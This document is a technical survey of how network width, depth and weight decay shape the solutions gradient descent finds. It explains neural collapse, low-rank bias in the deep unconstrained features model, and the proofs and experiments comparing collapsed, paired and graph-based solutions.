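# How network width and weight decay affect the solutions gradient descent finds, and whether infinite width prevents global optimality

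## Width, weight decay and the solutions a classifier can reach

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph of a handwritten digit, to one of K classes. It consists of layers of neurons, and the width of a layer is the number of neurons in it. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after a simple nonlinear step. Training adjusts the weights until the network classifies a set of labelled examples correctly. Engineers commonly build over-parameterised networks, which have far more weights than this requires and can reach roughly zero error on their training examples with many different sets of weights. Xu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) that which of these solutions training reaches depends on how the network computes its output from its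 weights, on the weights it starts from and on the optimiser.

Weight decay is a common way to rank the solutions. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so of two networks that fit the examples equally well, the one with smaller weights ranks higher. A wider network can compute everything a narrower one can at the same penalty, so width should be no disadvantage. Yet in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) found that in a simplified model of a deep classifier, gradient descent (the standard training procedure) ends at a worse total of error and penalty when the network is wider: "a larger width leads to a larger loss". They concluded that, at least in this model, infinite width keeps gradient descent from the best solution.

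Researchers had reasons to expect the opposite. A decade earlier, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro trained networks of increasing width without any penalty (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014). On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, 32 hidden neurons were enough for zero training error, but the error on new images kept falling as they added more. Most weight settings that fit the training set would do badly on new images, so they inferred that the training procedure itself favoured simple solutions, an effect now known as implicit regularisation. They suggested that the ideal might be an infinitely wide network, constrained only by the simplicity of the solution.

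### The regularised loss

With weight decay, training tries to minimise

R(θ) = F(θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ‖²

where θ stands for all the weights together, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares and λ is the strength of weight decay. F is the fit term, which measures the error on the training examples. The whole of R is the regularised loss.

The two fit terms considered here are squared error and cross-entropy. A classifier produces one score per class, and squared error compares these scores with a target that has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. Cross-entropy turns the scores into probabilities (it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum) and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. It never reaches zero at finite weights. Once every example is classified correctly, scaling the scores up always lowers it further. The weight decay penalty stops that growth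 and gives the regularised loss a minimum at finite weights.

The effect of a given λ depends on each paper's convention. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) sums the fit term over examples and multiplies the penalty by λ/2. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) averages the fit term and multiplies the penalty by λ. With a thousand examples, averaging instead of summing moves the minimum exactly as multiplying λ by a thousand would.

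Gradient descent changes all the weights by a small step in the direction in which the regularised loss falls fastest, and repeats. Theorists often study the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, because it is a differential equation:

dθ/dt = −∇R(θ)

The penalty contributes −λθ to the right-hand side, so each weight shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, hence "decay". (Under the popular optimiser Adam, shrinking the weights directly and adding the penalty to the loss are no longer the same thing.)

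Gradient flow comes to rest at points where the gradient is zero, which can be global minima, local minima or saddles. A global minimum has the lowest regularised loss possible for the given network, data and λ. At a local minimum, no small change of the weights lowers the regularised loss. A local minimum is spurious if a distant setting of the weights has a lower regularised loss. At a saddle, some small change does lower it. Gradient descent usually escapes a saddle eventually, but it cannot leave a spurious local minimum because every small step raises the regularised loss.

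### Rescaling a single neuron

One neuron is enough to show how the penalty separates solutions that the fit term cannot tell apart. Take a neuron with input weights w and output weight a, and let it compute

a·max(0, w·x)

The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Multiplying w by a positive number c and dividing a by c leaves the output the same for every input x, because max(0, cz) = c max(0, z). This rescaling can change the penalty, (λ/2)(a² + ‖w‖²). If a = 4 and w has length 1, the squares add up to 17. With c = 2, a and the length of w are both 2, and the squares add up to 8. With c = 4, a = 1 and w has length 4, so the sum is 17 again.

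The balanced setting always has the smallest penalty. Rescaling does not change the product |a|‖w‖, and since (|a| − ‖w‖)² cannot be negative, a² + ‖w‖² is at least 2|a|‖w‖, with equality exactly when the two lengths are equal. Neyshabur and colleagues used this inequality to show that weight decay in a network with one hidden layer is equivalent to a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute output weights, with every input weight vector limited to length 1. A penalty on absolute values, known in statistics as the lasso, tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero. Shenouda and colleagues give the general version, the neural balance theorem. In a network of any architecture, at any global minimum of the regularised loss, the incoming and outgoing weights of each ReLU neuron have equal length.

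Gradient flow finds this balance without difficulty. Xu and colleagues follow the imbalance a² − ‖w‖² of a neuron in a network with one hidden layer. The fit term pushes a² and ‖w‖² up or down at the same rate, so its effect on the difference cancels and only weight decay remains:

a(t)² − ‖w(t)‖² = e^(−2λt)·(a(0)² − ‖w(0)‖²)

Without weight decay, each neuron's initial imbalance persists throughout training. With λ = 0.01, it falls by a factor of e every 50 units of time, whatever the width. Imbalance therefore cannot explain why a wide network still has a high regularised loss after long training.

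A balanced neuron can also be split into two neurons, each with weights a/√2 and w/√2, without changing the regularised loss. Each computes half of the original output and carries half of the original penalty. A wide network may therefore spread a function over many neurons pointing the same way and have the same regularised loss as a narrow network that uses a single neuron.

### Adding neurons that do nothing

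Suppose someone hands over the global minimum of a network with m hidden neurons. Add one more neuron and set all its weights, incoming and outgoing, to zero. The output does not change, because the new neuron contributes nothing to it, and the penalty does not change, because the new squares are all zero. The wider network has thus matched the best regularised loss of the narrower one, and its own best may be lower still:

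lowest R at width m + 1 ≤ lowest R at width m

Padding the weight matrices with rows and columns of zeros makes the same trick work in a deep network. Wei and colleagues proved the related result that the largest achievable margin never falls as layers get wider, because the larger network can directly implement the smaller one. The margin is the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds the highest other score on the hardest training example, when the weights have total length 1.

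In networks with one hidden layer, the lowest value also stops falling at a finite width. For a network with a single output and n training examples, Neyshabur and colleagues showed that any width above n gives the same minimum as an infinitely wide layer. For networks with several outputs, Shenouda and colleagues showed that an optimal solution needs a width of at most n².

If a wider network still ends training at a higher regularised loss, the cause is the training procedure, because the wide network has a solution at least as good as the narrow network's and gradient descent did not find it. There is little reason to expect gradient descent to reach the narrow network's solution padded with zero-weight neurons. A neuron whose weights are all zero has zero gradient and stays at zero, but training normally begins with random weights, so every neuron is active from the start.

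The argument holds only if λ and the scaling of the layers stay fixed as the width changes. Many theoretical treatments of infinite width divide the output by m so that it stays finite as neurons are added. Doubling the width with idle neurons then halves the output. To restore it, each of the old neurons must double its product |a|‖w‖, which doubles the penalty. Unless the penalty is also averaged over neurons, the lowest regularised loss can then rise with width because of the scaling, not gradient descent. Dividing by √m has a milder effect: doubling the width multiplies the penalty by √2. A comparison between widths therefore has to state how the output and penalty are scaled, and whether λ was retuned.

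### Neural collapse

Súkeník and colleagues observed the effect in a simplified model that grew out of an attempt to explain an experimental finding. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied image classifiers that continue training long after they have stopped making mistakes on their training set. They looked at the features, which are the vector of numbers the last hidden layer produces for each image. A final weight matrix converts these features into class scores. Across 480 trained models, covering seven datasets and three families of architecture, they repeatedly found the same geometry in the features and named it neural collapse.

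As training went on, the feature vectors of all images in a class converged until they nearly matched their class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, with those angles as large as possible for K vectors. The rows of the final weight matrix lined up with the class means. The classifier came to pick the class whose mean was nearest to the image's feature vector.

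The arrangement of the class means is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of the vectors is −1/(K−1). Three classes form an equilateral triangle around the centre, with 120 degrees between the vectors, and four form a tetrahedron. For ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees.

Papyan and colleagues used weight decay in every run (a strength of 0.0001 for ImageNet, the largest dataset, and 0.0005 for the others), so their measurements cannot show whether weight decay favours the collapsed geometry or gradient descent would reach it anyway. They measured only the last layer. Later experimenters found much the same pattern in earlier layers, known as deep neural collapse.

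### The deep unconstrained features model

To explain the pattern, Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed leaving out most of the network. An over-parameterised network can send its training images almost anywhere in feature space, they reasoned, so one may as well treat the features as free variables and optimise them together with the final weight matrix. If H is the matrix whose columns are the features, W the final weights, b a vector of added constants (biases) and Y the matrix of targets, the squared error in their unconstrained features model is

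½·‖WH + b·1ᵀ − Y‖²

where 1ᵀ, a row of ones, adds the same b to every column, and ‖·‖² of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. They added no weight decay. Gradient descent from a small random start still approached neural collapse.

The deep version keeps several layers after the free features. Let there be K classes with n examples each, N = Kn examples in total, and let d be the width. The free features form a matrix H₁ with d rows and N columns. L weight matrices W₁, …, W_L follow, with the ReLU, written σ, between them. In the form that Súkeník and colleagues use, simplified here to a single λ, the regularised loss is

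(1/2N)·‖W_L σ(W_{L−1} σ(… σ(W₁H₁) …)) − Y‖² + (λ/2)·(‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖² + ‖H₁‖²)

When L = 1, this is the original model without the biases and with an added penalty. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, study the same model with cross-entropy as the fit term and, for most of their results, remove the ReLUs. A purely linear classifier would normally be too weak to be interesting, but here the free features stand in for all the earlier nonlinear layers.

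In this model, d is both the width of the layers and the length of the feature vectors. The padding argument still applies, because one can add a row of zeros to H₁ and zero rows and columns to the weight matrices, and the ReLU of zero is zero. Most of the trainable numbers are features. In one set-up that Súkeník and colleagues trained, with ten classes, fifty examples per class, four weight layers and a width of 30, H₁ has 15,000 entries and the weight matrices have 3,000 in total.

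The model leaves out the images and the layers that would normally process them. An example enters only through its label, so the model cannot represent how hard a dataset is or how similar two classes look. Mixon and colleagues stress that the features exist only for the training set, so the model does not describe performance on new images. Garrod and Keating add that the assumption of free features has good experimental support for over-parameterised networks but may hold less well for smaller or more constrained ones.

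The most serious objection, at least for questions about weight decay, is that the model penalises the features directly, through the term ‖H₁‖². In an ordinary network, weight decay acts on the weights of the earlier layers and affects the size of the features only indirectly. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, list this difference among the main weaknesses of the regularised model. Each new training example adds a column to H₁ and so adds to the penalty, while in an ordinary network new examples add no weights and nothing to the penalty. Any result about the model's global minima depends on this penalty, and experiments on whole networks are needed to find out how far it carries over.

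### The rank of the collapsed solution

The candidate solutions in the deep model differ mainly in how many dimensions they use. Any matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular directions and a second rotation. The stretch factors are its singular values, and the number of nonzero ones is its rank. The sum of a matrix's squared entries equals the sum of its squared singular values, so weight decay also penalizes singular values.

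For the linear version of the model, Garrod and Keating show that wherever the gradient is zero, all the matrices from H₁ to W_L share the same nonzero singular values, and the singular directions of neighbouring matrices align. A singular value s in each of the L + 1 matrices therefore becomes s^(L+1) in the output. When d is at least K, the regularised loss at such a point depends only on the matrix of output scores, so the lowest possible loss is the same at every width from K upwards.

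In the collapsed solution all examples of a class share one feature vector in every modelled layer, and the K class vectors spread out symmetrically. Its rank depends on the fit term. Squared error without biases asks the network to reproduce the targets themselves, and the K target vectors are perpendicular to each other. The class vectors of the collapsed solution are then perpendicular too, and they span K dimensions. Cross-entropy is less demanding. Adding the same number to all the scores of an example leaves its probabilities unchanged, so one direction in the space of scores carries no information. The collapsed solution does without that direction, its class vectors form the simplex described above, and because they sum to zero they span only K−1 dimensions. (Biases have the same effect under squared error: in the model of Mixon and colleagues the bias supplies the average of the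 targets, and the features need only K−1 dimensions for the rest.)

A network can fit the data with far fewer dimensions than that. Under cross-entropy, two dimensions are enough for any number of classes. If the class vectors lie at different points on a circle and the final weights point in the same directions, each example scores highest on its own class. Squared error needs an output of rank K, but the last ReLU can turn a low-rank matrix into a full-rank one, so the layers before it may still use few dimensions. Solutions that fit the data with class vectors spanning fewer dimensions than in the collapsed solutions are called low-rank solutions.

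Lower-rank solutions separate the classes less. Ten vectors spaced evenly around a circle are only 36 degrees from their neighbours, compared with 96 degrees in the simplex, so the scores have to be almost six times as large to keep neighbouring classes equally far apart. However, each matrix has only two nonzero singular values, compared with nine in the collapsed solution. Which solution has the smaller weight decay penalty depends on the number of layers.

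## Proofs about which solution has the lowest regularised loss

The number of layers matters because a longer chain of multiplications can produce a large number with a smaller penalty. Suppose D numbers must multiply to a target s, and the penalty is the sum of their squares. The penalty is smallest when every number equals s^(1/D), which gives D·s^(2/D). With two factors, the smallest penalty is 10² + 10² = 200 for a target of 100 and 2 for a target of 1. With four factors the penalties are 40 and 4, and with twenty they are about 32 and 20. In a long chain the size of the target has little effect on the penalty, but any nonzero target still requires a penalty of roughly 1 per factor.

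Matrices follow the same rule, one singular value at a time. Among all the ways to write a matrix Z as a product of D matrices, the lowest possible sum of squared entries is

D·(s₁^(2/D) + s₂^(2/D) + …)

where s₁, s₂, … are the nonzero singular values of Z. The sum in brackets is a power of what mathematicians call the Schatten quasi-norm. With two factors the exponent is 1, so one singular value of 2 costs the same as two singular values of 1. With three factors the single value contributes 1.59 to the sum and the pair still contributes 2. With ten factors the figures are 1.15 and 2. As D grows, every term approaches 1 and the sum approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank.

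In a deep network, weight decay therefore acts almost like a penalty on rank, although it isn't defined in terms of rank. Súkeník and colleagues call this effect a low-rank bias and say it is why deep neural collapse is not optimal.

### Pairing the classes

The linear version of the deep model with cross-entropy is the easiest place to see the effect. The features and the L weight matrices form a chain of L + 1 factors. At the cheapest factorisation, the regularised loss depends only on the matrix of scores Z:

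R = F(Z) + (λ/2)(L + 1)·(s₁^(2/(L+1)) + s₂^(2/(L+1)) + …)

Garrod and Keating used this formula to compare the collapsed solution with another solution they had noticed in experiments. The case described here has one example per class and an even number of classes. In the collapsed solution, each example's score for its own class exceeds its score for every other class by α, and Z has K−1 nonzero singular values, all equal to α.

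The rival solution groups the classes into pairs. Its score matrix has 2-by-2 blocks along the diagonal, each with rows (α, −α) and (−α, α), and zeros elsewhere. An example therefore scores α on its own class, −α on the partner class and 0 on the others. Each block has one nonzero singular value, 2α, so the whole matrix has K/2 of them.

In the paired solution, the two classes of a pair sit at opposite ends of an axis, and the axes of different pairs are perpendicular. Four classes form the corners of a square, and six form the corners of an octahedron. With ten classes, the paired solution uses five dimensions instead of the collapsed solution's nine, and it separates classes from different pairs almost as widely, by 90 degrees instead of 96.

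The fit terms of the two solutions are

collapsed: F = log(1 + (K−1)·e^(−α))

paired: F = log(1 + (K−2)·e^(−α) + e^(−2α))

At the same α the paired solution fits slightly better, because one of the wrong classes, the partner, trails by 2α instead of α. The penalties are

collapsed: (λ/2)(L+1)·(K−1)·α^(2/(L+1))

paired: (λ/2)(L+1)·(K/2)·(2α)^(2/(L+1))

Dividing the paired penalty by the collapsed one gives a ratio that contains neither α nor λ:

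(K/2)·2^(2/(L+1)) / (K−1)

The ratio is 0.88 for ten classes and L = 2, 0.95 for K = 6 and L = 2, and 0.94 for K = 4 and L = 3. In these three cases the paired solution fits better and has the smaller penalty. For K = 4 and L = 2 the paired solution still fits better, but the ratio is 1.06, so its penalty is larger.

If the ratio is below 1, the paired solution has a lower regularised loss than the collapsed solution, even at the α that minimises the collapsed solution's loss. Adjusting the paired solution's scale can only lower its loss further. When K is odd, the leftover class gets its own dimension and the argument still works. Garrod and Keating conclude that no collapsed solution is a global minimum if K ≥ 4 and L ≥ 3, or if K ≥ 6 and L = 2. The result holds for every width of at least K and for any number of examples per class, since extra examples multiply the singular values of both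 solutions by the same factor.

For K = 10, L = 2, one example per class and λ = 2^(−10) (about 0.001), minimising the two formulas over α gives a regularised loss of about 0.055 for the collapsed solution and 0.049 for the paired one. The fit term makes up less than a tenth of either total. With λ = 2^(−20), the losses fall to about 0.000081 and 0.000071. These figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured in a training run. As λ shrinks, the absolute gap vanishes, but the ratio of the paired loss to the collapsed loss stays at about 0.88.

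Garrod and Keating's theorem contradicts a 2023 theorem by Dang and colleagues, which stated that collapse is optimal in almost the same model, a deep linear one with cross-entropy and a bias in the last layer. The 2023 proof finds a lower bound on the regularised loss that depends on the singular values of the features, and shows that only a collapsed solution can attain it. Garrod and Keating point out that K−1 of a collapsed solution's singular values must be equal and the last must be zero. The singular values of the paired solution make the bound lower than any set that meets this condition, so the proof does not rule out solutions better than collapse. The corresponding proof for L = 1 does not have this problem because its bound depends only on the total size of the weights, and a collapsed solution can have any total size.

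### More layers, fewer dimensions

With enough layers, even the two-dimensional solution, which spaces the class vectors evenly on a circle, becomes worthwhile despite needing larger scores. It can be compared with the other two solutions by scaling all three so that the correct score exceeds the closest wrong one by 1. When λ is small, the solution with the lowest penalty at this scale is best. For ten classes, the collapsed solution then has nine singular values of 1, the paired solution has five of 2, and the circle has two of about 26. At each depth, the penalty is proportional to the sum of s^(2/(L+1)) over the singular values s, and the table gives these sums.

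| Weight layers L | Collapsed (rank 9) | Paired (rank 5) | Circle (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 3.6 |

Of the three solutions, the collapsed one has the lowest regularised loss at L = 1, the paired one from L = 2 to L = 4, and the circle from L = 5 onwards. Other arrangements, such as ones in three or four dimensions, may have a lower regularised loss than all three at some depths.

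Garrod and colleagues explain the same effect by fixing the size of the matrices and asking how large an output they can produce. Let the size of a matrix be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If L + 1 aligned matrices of size 1 each have r equal singular values, their product has size r^(−L/2). For ten classes and L = 4, a chain of rank 2 therefore produces an output about 20 times as large as a collapsed chain of rank 9. The circle, which has rank 2, needs an output only about 12 times as large as the collapsed solution's to match its lead, so at this depth it achieves a larger lead with matrices of the same size. At L = 3 the output of the rank 2 chain is only about 9.5 times as large, so the circle's lead is smaller.

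Garrod and Keating proved that this happens in general. For any two score matrix shapes of different rank, if the lower-rank shape gives every example its highest score on the correct class, then beyond some number of layers it has the lower regularised loss when each shape is at its best scale. The only exception is when λ is so large that the best scale for both is zero. Since two dimensions are enough to classify any number of classes, every solution of higher rank has a higher loss than some rank-2 solution once the network has enough layers. They proved a similar result for some kinds of unequal class sizes, when λ is small and L is large.

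They also described how the global minimum changes as the number of layers L grows, which depends on how λ changes with L. If λ falls faster than 1/L, the best solution classifies every training example correctly. After the output is rescaled to size 1, all but at most two of its singular values are zero or shrink at least exponentially in L. If λ stays constant or falls more slowly than 1/L, the best solution's output shrinks towards zero.

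The formula for R shows why the rate 1/L is the threshold. In a very deep model, each dimension in use adds about λ(L + 1)/2 to the penalty, whatever its singular value. A network with all its weights at zero has no penalty and a fit term of log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes. With λ = 0.01, the penalty for even two dimensions exceeds 2.3 once L passes roughly 230.

Garrod and colleagues identified the best arrangement at very large depth. They looked for the smallest sum of squared weights and features that gives every example a lead of at least 1, and found that the class vectors lie evenly spaced on a circle. Their proof covers only symmetric score matrices without negative eigenvalues, with identical scores for all examples of a class and equal lengths for all class vectors. It leaves open whether some less regular solution does better still. (The same paper shows that the thresholds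 K ≥ 4, L ≥ 3 and K ≥ 6, L = 2 apply to training without weight decay too.)

### Ten classes in five dimensions

Pairing the classes does not work in a linear model with squared error, because the output must have rank K and a product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors. In a model with ReLUs, the last ReLU can restore the missing rank.

Súkeník and colleagues used this in 2024, before the cross-entropy results. They first simplified the model by removing every ReLU except the last. The features and the weight matrices before that ReLU then form a chain of L factors, so the penalty on them is a sum of singular values raised to the power 2/L. They then constructed an explicit solution for the full model, with all its ReLUs.

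Suppose r points are joined in pairs by r(r−1)/2 lines, and each line stands for one class, so five points give ten classes. Each intermediate layer has one neuron for each point, and a class activates only the two neurons at the ends of its line. The ten class vectors therefore span only five dimensions. Two class vectors are 60 degrees apart if their lines share a point and perpendicular otherwise. None of the entries is negative, so the ReLUs in these layers change nothing.

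The last hidden layer has one neuron for each line. Each neuron gives a weight of −1 to the two endpoints of its own line and +1 to every other point. For an input from a given class, the neuron adds the weights of the two endpoints of that class's line. After rescaling, the sum is −1 if the two lines are the same, 0 if they share one endpoint and 1 if they share none.

For ten classes, these sums form a 10-by-10 matrix with −1 along the diagonal. Its rank is still 5, because the previous layer supplied only five dimensions. The ReLU then turns every −1 into 0 and leaves the other entries unchanged. The resulting matrix has rank 10, so the final weight matrix can combine the ten neurons to give each class its own target.

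Graph theorists call the pattern of lines that share a point a triangular graph. Before the last ReLU, the solution has rank r, which grows only like the square root of the number of classes and is 45 for 990 classes. In a wider layer, several neurons can replace one as long as their squared weights add up to the same total, so the regularised loss of this solution does not depend on the width.

Súkeník and colleagues proved that the graph solution has a lower regularised loss than the collapsed solution whenever K ≥ 6 and L ≥ 4, or K ≥ 10 and L = 3. If K is not of the form r(r−1)/2, they combine two solutions that share no neurons. With twelve classes, for example, they can use the graph solution for ten and the collapsed solution for the other two.

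Their formulas also give the size of the advantage in particular cases. With ten classes, 50 examples per class, L = 4 and λ = 0.004, numerical minimisation gives a regularised loss of about 0.215 for the best collapsed solution and 0.175 for the graph solution, which is 19 per cent lower.

The advantage grows with the number of classes. As K increases, the regularised loss of the graph solution divided by that of the collapsed solution is at most of order

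K^((3−L)/(2(L+1)))

provided the collapsed solution stays clearly better than setting all weights to zero, which gives a regularised loss of 0.5. The improvement is slow for moderate depth. With L = 4 the exponent is −1/10, so a thousandfold increase in the number of classes halves the bound. For very large L the exponent approaches −1/2. At L = 3 it is zero and the bound carries no information, although Súkeník and colleagues found a large gap when they computed the ratio for many classes.

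The graph solution is not always the best one available. It needs at least six classes, but in training runs Súkeník and colleagues found solutions with lower regularised loss than collapse for as few as three classes when L ≥ 4, and for seven classes when L = 3. Collapse therefore stops being optimal at fewer classes than the thresholds in their theorem, which are set by when the graph solution beats collapse.

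Garrod and Keating extended the result to models with both ReLUs and cross-entropy loss, where the collapsed solution is not a global minimum if K ≥ 10 and L ≥ 5, or if K > 16 and L = 4. They proved that no collapsed solution with ReLUs has a lower regularised loss than the best collapsed solution of the linear model, then constructed a low-rank solution with a loss below this bound.

For this proof, Garrod and Keating make the technical assumption that a ReLU never shrinks the average of a layer's class vectors relative to the differences between them. Without this assumption, a collapsed solution might start with a large average and very small differences, which would make its early layers almost rank 1, and enlarge the differences later. They saw no such solutions in their experiments, where the assumption always held.

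### Examples of the same class still coincide

The low-rank solutions lack only one part of deep neural collapse, the symmetric spread of the class vectors. Súkeník and colleagues proved that at every global minimum of the ReLU model with squared error, examples of the same class have identical last-layer features.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose two examples of the same class had different last-layer features at a global minimum. In this model, each example has its own column of free features, which affects no other example. Using either of the two feature vectors for the whole class, with the same weights, would therefore also have to be optimal. The gradient with respect to the last weight matrix would then have to be zero in both cases, which the algebra shows is possible only if the two vectors are equal.

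The paper proves an approximate version of this result for the earlier layers. If a slightly smoothed function replaces the ReLU, the distance between examples of the same class in every layer has an upper bound that goes to zero as the smoothing does. It remains open whether these examples must coincide exactly in all layers of the original model, though they did by the end of every training run in the paper.

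Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, connected this property to rank in ordinary networks, without free features. Wherever the gradient of the regularised loss is zero, the gradients of the fit term and the weight decay term cancel, so each weight matrix is proportional to the gradient of the fit term. Each example contributes a rank-1 matrix to that gradient. If all the examples of each class coincide at some layer, the layers after it receive only K distinct contributions, one per class, so their weight matrices have rank at most K. If the examples nearly coincide, the distance from each of these weight matrices to a matrix of rank K is at most a constant times the remaining variation within classes, divided by λ.

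Weight decay therefore reduces the rank to at most K once the examples of each class have merged, even if the solution is not a global minimum. Collapsed and low-rank solutions both satisfy this limit, and the theorems on depth are about which has the lower regularised loss.

### Where collapse is optimal

In several simpler settings the collapsed solution is a global minimum, and the Schatten sum explains most of them.

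With two classes, the collapsed solution already has the lowest rank that can separate them. In the linear model with cross-entropy, that rank is K−1 = 1. With ReLUs and squared error, it is 2 in the intermediate layers. Features there are non-negative, so two feature vectors on a single line through the origin must point the same way. Because the later layers have no biases, scaling their input only scales their output, so the two outputs also point the same way and cannot match perpendicular targets. Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert proved in 2023 that collapse is optimal for two classes at any depth.

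With a single weight layer, L = 1, the exponent 2/(L+1) equals 1 and the penalty is proportional to the sum of the singular values. This sum is convex, so the penalty of an average of matrices is never higher than the average of their penalties. Cross-entropy is also convex in the scores. Relabelling the classes of any solution in every possible way and averaging the resulting score matrices therefore does not raise the regularised loss. The average treats all classes alike, and it has the collapsed shape once the one direction that cross-entropy ignores is removed.

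Averaging the paired solution in this way gives exactly the collapsed solution. For L ≥ 2 the exponent is below 1, so the penalty is no longer convex and averaging can raise it. A mixture of many different pairings has far more nonzero singular values than any single pairing.

When L = 1, every global minimum is collapsed, and every other point with zero gradient is a saddle with at least one direction in which the regularised loss curves downwards, according to a theorem of Zhu and colleagues summarised in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026). There are therefore no spurious local minima where gradient descent could get stuck. Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, study the case where the features must be non-negative, as they are after a ReLU. Non-negative vectors can be at most 90 degrees apart, so they cannot form the simplex, and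 the global minimum has perpendicular class vectors under both squared error and cross-entropy.

In *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, Tirer and Bruna (2022) showed that, with two weight layers and squared error, the solution with the lowest regularised loss has perpendicular class vectors at both levels. With a ReLU between the layers, only the features and the first weight matrix come before it, so the exponent 2/L is again 1 and low rank does not reduce the regularisation penalty.

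Tirer and Bruna also reported that in experiments with cross-entropy and two linear layers, the global minimum seemed to be a simplex. Garrod and Keating's theorem rules this out for six or more classes. Experiments can easily mislead here, because training may stop at a collapsed solution that does not have the lowest regularised loss.

With squared error and purely linear layers, collapse is optimal at any depth. A short calculation for one example per class shows why. The targets form the identity matrix, and the best score matrix lines up with it, so the regularised loss splits into K separate terms, one for each singular value s:

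(1/2K)·(1 − s)² + (λ/2)(L + 1)·s^(2/(L+1))

Each of the K singular values can be optimised separately, and the problem is the same for each, so they all have the same best value. If that value is nonzero, the best solution is the collapsed one, which keeps all K dimensions; otherwise it is zero. A solution of intermediate rank can be equally good only at the exact value of λ where the collapsed and zero solutions have the same loss. Under cross-entropy, the singular values cannot be optimised separately, because the loss depends on each score's lead over the others, and a few dimensions can provide that lead for many classes at once.

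The last exception covers commonly used architectures. A residual network, or ResNet, adds the output of each block of layers to the block's input, so a block with zero weights passes its input on unchanged. Transformers, which current language models use, also add each block's output to its input. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the global minima of such networks come arbitrarily close to collapse as the number of blocks grows. The theorem covers whole networks trained on actual inputs, with either squared error or cross-entropy. The networks must include LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales each feature vector to have mean zero and a fixed length.

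Residual connections remove the advantage of low rank because, in a deep network, preserving a dimension adds almost no weight-decay penalty. In an ordinary chain, a layer must multiply a number by about 1 to preserve it, and weight decay penalises that 1 in every layer. In a residual chain the multiplier is 1 + x, and weight decay penalises only x. To multiply a number by e^a over L blocks, each block needs x of about a/L, so the squares add up to about a²/L, which goes to zero as L grows. A deep enough residual network can therefore move its training examples to almost any arrangement with almost no penalty. The remaining penalty is on the final weight matrix, and when the feature vectors have fixed length, the collapsed arrangement minimises the regularised loss of that last step. The distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly like 1/√L.

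This theorem applies at constant λ when each ResNet block, or the corresponding part of a transformer block, contains one weight matrix. Standard designs use two in a row, so the multiplier becomes 1 + x². Each x then has to be about √(a/L), and the sum of the squares no longer shrinks with depth. For these designs, the proof works only if λ falls faster than 1/log L as the depth L grows, in every layer but the last. With constant λ the conclusion can fail, and Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset on which the global minimum does not approach collapse.

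## Experiments that vary width and weight decay in a simplified model

The proofs rank the solutions but don't show which of them gradient descent reaches, so Súkeník and colleagues trained the deep unconstrained features model with ReLUs and squared error. Their main experiment used four weight layers, ten classes, 50 examples per class and a width of 30. They set λ to 0.004 for every matrix and the learning rate, which multiplies the gradient in each step, to 0.5. They ran the training ten times.

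On average, the final regularised loss was below that of the best collapsed solution (about 0.215) and fairly close to that of the graph solution (about 0.175). The class vectors in the intermediate layers spanned five to eight dimensions, compared with ten for the collapsed solution, and all the intermediate layers within a run had the same rank. In a few runs the angles between the class vectors matched the graph solution, so gradient descent can find that arrangement without being given any information about its structure.

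All ten runs had the same settings but reached solutions of several different ranks. They cannot all have found the global minimum unless solutions of different rank have exactly the same regularised loss. The graph solution may not be the global minimum either. With 6 and 15 classes, gradient descent found variants that differ from it only around the last ReLU and have a slightly lower regularised loss.

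### More layers and more classes

With two classes or two weight layers, training reached the collapsed solution whatever the other settings, in agreement with the proofs for these cases. Three weight layers are a borderline case. With six classes, Súkeník and colleagues found some low-rank solutions whose regularised loss was slightly higher than that of collapse or equal to it to four decimal places. With seven classes, the difference in loss was still extremely small.

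With four layers and four classes, gradient descent found a solution that resembles the graph solution in which the classes are the sides of a square and the neurons are its corners. Each class vector is perpendicular to the class vector for the opposite side and at an angle of less than 90 degrees to the other two. The four vectors span three dimensions.

Collapsed solutions became hard to find as the number of layers or classes grew. With seven layers, 15 classes and λ = 0.0025, the class vectors in the early layers spanned only three dimensions, half as many as in the graph solution.

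Garrod and colleagues saw the same dependence on depth in the linear model with cross-entropy and no weight decay. They trained networks of width 100 on ten classes, five times at each depth, and measured the effective rank of the score matrix:

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = sᵢ/(s₁ + s₂ + …)

A matrix with r equal nonzero singular values has an effective rank of r. If some of the nonzero singular values are much smaller than the others, the effective rank is lower than the ordinary rank. The effective rank fell as the number of layers increased.

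### Stronger weight decay, lower rank

To test the effect of weight decay, Súkeník and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 15 classes five times at each of several values of λ. The stronger the weight decay, the lower the average rank at the end of training. Training sometimes reached the collapsed solution when weight decay was very weak, but never when it was very strong.

The graph solution is better than collapse at every λ. When training with a small λ ends in collapse, gradient descent has therefore missed a better solution, although the absolute difference between the two is small.

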